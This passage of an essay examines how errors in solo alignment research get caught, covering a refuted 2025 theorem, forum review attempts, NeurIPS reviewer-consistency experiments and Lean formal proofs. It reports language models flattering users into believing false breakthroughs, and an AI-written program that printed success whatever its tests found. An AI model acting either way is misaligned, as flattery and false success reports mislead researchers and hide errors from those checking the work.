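In mid-October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed this was wrong. They were working through the proof for a project at Dovetail, Alex Altair's research team, and wanted numerical support for a tighter limit before trying to prove one. Instead they found a case that broke the existing limit, and later one in which the error ratio grew without bound. The proof had shrunk all the errors until they were tiny, then used an approximation that seemed safe at that size. But the shrinking also reduced the probabilities involved, so the part the approximation ignored didn't become negligible.

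Several people had come close to finding the flaw earlier. Gillen had commented on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that the shrinking step felt like magic and made him suspicious, though the rest made sense to him. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar numerical counterexamples but "thought it was just numerical error". Gillen assumed the same about his own and spent a full day looking for a bug in his code. After checking the counterexample, Wentworth and Lorell thought there was a more than 80% chance that it was fatal to a large part of their theory. They posted their attempts to repair it underneath.

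Two people wrote the flawed proof, and both explained away the same warning, so having a collaborator didn't prevent the mistake. Gillen and Harwood found it because they needed the theorem for their own work and had a reason to keep investigating when the numbers looked strange. Few solo researchers have readers who need their results in this way.

The precision of the claim probably also helped people find the error. Jenner and colleagues had argued that a critic of a vague claim must refute every possible reading of it, while one counterexample is enough to refute a precise claim. The 2025 theorem gave a number and was refuted in about eight weeks, whereas the informal claims of 2021 and 2022 stood for more than a year. That's only one comparison, and by 2025 Wentworth also had a group of people building directly on his work, so precision can't fully explain the difference.

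### Organising reviews on the forum

Some researchers tried to make checking depend less on luck. In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (February 2021), Adam Shimi asked Alignment Forum readers which posts deserved a proper review, and got seven answers. He then worked with Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret on *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, a series meant to find out what peer review for alignment might look like. They first reviewed *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, an essay about what AI developers could do with a trillion times more computing power.

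One reader wanted authors to be able to invite people to try to destroy an idea, with some public credit for posts that survived. Shimi similarly had in mind a review that authors could request for polished work, with a tag for work that passed. Such a tag would have been valuable to independent researchers, who have no employer to vouch for them. But the series did not become a permanent review service.

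Time is an obvious obstacle. Another forum reviewer spent about eight hours on an interpretability paper, half of it rereading the paper and refreshing their memory of earlier work, and still warned that the subject was outside their expertise. If 100 solo researchers each published five substantial posts a year, and two people spent eight hours reviewing each post, the reviews would take 8,000 hours a year, or between four and five full-time jobs. A large funder could pay for that, but it would have more trouble finding reviewers who could spot a flaw like the one in the 2025 theorem, since most such people would rather do their own research.

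### How reliable conference committees are

Conferences have a permanent system for reviewing papers, and the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, have tested theirs twice. In 2014 they gave 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%. In 2021 they repeated the experiment with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23%.

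These disagreement rates are worse than they look, because the conference rejects most papers and the committees could easily agree on the weak ones. In both experiments, each committee rejected about half or more of the papers the other accepted. Two committees that each picked 23% of papers at random would disagree on about 35%, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

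The experiments measured disagreement about which papers to accept. A committee can reject a correct paper because it seems dull, and two committees can both accept a paper without noticing its bug. The results therefore give reason to doubt that one acceptance or rejection is good evidence of a paper's quality, but they don't show how many errors reviewers catch. Solo researchers can also submit to NeurIPS, but unlike most employees, they don't have a colleague who reads the paper before they send it.

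### AI assistants as critics and flatterers

A person working alone can now ask an AI model for criticism at any hour. Byrnes shows nearly all his complete drafts to language models before publishing and asks them to find mistakes, unexplained jargon and things to cut. He says the models' advice is still usually bad but occasionally useful, and he doesn't use them as partners in novel research.

For people with less expertise, praise is the bigger danger. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025) warned that growing numbers of people believed they had made an important discovery with a language model's help, and that the large majority had fooled themselves. It advised them to test their ideas even if they felt confident. In the discussion, one participant offered what they called a wild guess that language models might have increased the number of such people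 tenfold.

A model's praise is weak evidence that a theory is right if the model praises nearly every theory. Suppose 5% of ambitious new theories are right, and a model praises 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. Its praise then raises the chance that a theory is right from 5% to only about 5.3%. An author who has heard no other opinion may give the praise much more weight than that.

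One reader of the warning had been developing a theory in the style of early cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. He thought he had used AI only to organise his reasoning, so he half-convinced himself that the warning didn't apply to him and kept working, but with a sense of dread. He struggled to find anyone willing to engage with his ideas, and the experts he contacted never replied. He supposed that they were swamped with nonsense that looked like his work. If he was right, AI flattery harms even careful solo researchers, because the people it misleads fill the inboxes of the few experts who could check careful work.

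AI models are more useful when they produce something a person can verify. After the 2025 theorem failed, Lorell (2025) published a replacement on 31 October in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The new theorem measured error differently, and his numerical tests found no violations. A reader then had an AI model write a program to search for counterexamples and reported that it found none, but admitted to not having read the code. The first version of that program ended by printing that all the examples verified the theorem, regardless of what the individual tests had found.

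A formal proof is much harder to fake because a computer checks every step. About a year after the flawed theorem, Lorell spent roughly a month using AI models to prove the larger result that had depended on it, in the formal proof language Lean. The proof shows that a certain error grows by a factor of at most 1,771. That bound is far looser than the 9 he and Wentworth had once expected, though numerical tests suggest the true figure is around 2. Lorell had not examined the proof's details carefully and thought it unfit for human readers.

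Lorell could trust the proof as long as the statement at the top was the one he meant to prove. His proof also settled a formal version of the same conjecture that another researcher had written independently and without AI. Checking the statement is worthwhile, because a contributor who extended the result to more observations noticed only after finishing the Lean proof that it covered a different condition from the one intended.

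The same discussion included one failure and one success in using AI models without formal proof. One person spent about two weeks prompting a model that reported a similar result, then another week asking it for a formal version. They gave up because the model had found and fixed flaws dozens of times, and they couldn't tell how much of the argument was real. But when someone proposed a stronger conjecture, a reader posted a short counterexample written by Claude Opus 5, and the proposer agreed that the conjecture was false. So a solo theorist can already get some useful criticism from a model if their claims are precise, but much less if they have a vague theory of agency, because there is no definite statement for a counterexample to refute.

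### Why corrections do not give an error rate

These cases show that readers find some errors in solo and small-team work, occasionally within weeks. They can't show what share of errors readers find, because unnoticed errors leave no record. Wentworth and Byrnes are also far from typical, since many capable people read their work and both respond to criticism in public. A newcomer whose post gets two comments could make the same mistakes and never hear about them.

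Counting corrections could make the group with fewer errors look more careless. In a hypothetical case, solo researchers publish 100 posts containing 30 serious errors, and readers find three of them. Organisations publish 100 papers containing 15 serious errors, and colleagues and readers find nine. A count of corrections would make the organisations look three times as careless, although they made half as many errors.

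A funder could get a better estimate by paying two reviewers to check the same sample of posts independently. Suppose the first finds ten errors and the second finds eight, including four that the first also found. The second reviewer has found 40% of the first one's errors. If she has found the same share of all the errors, there are about 20 in total. The two reviewers have found 14 between them, so they have both missed about six. The true number is probably higher, because some errors, like the false theorem of 2025, are hard for everyone to see. Checking a similar sample of papers from organisations in the same way would show whether solo work contains more errors, and comparing both lists with the corrections already published would show whose errors go unnoticed more often.
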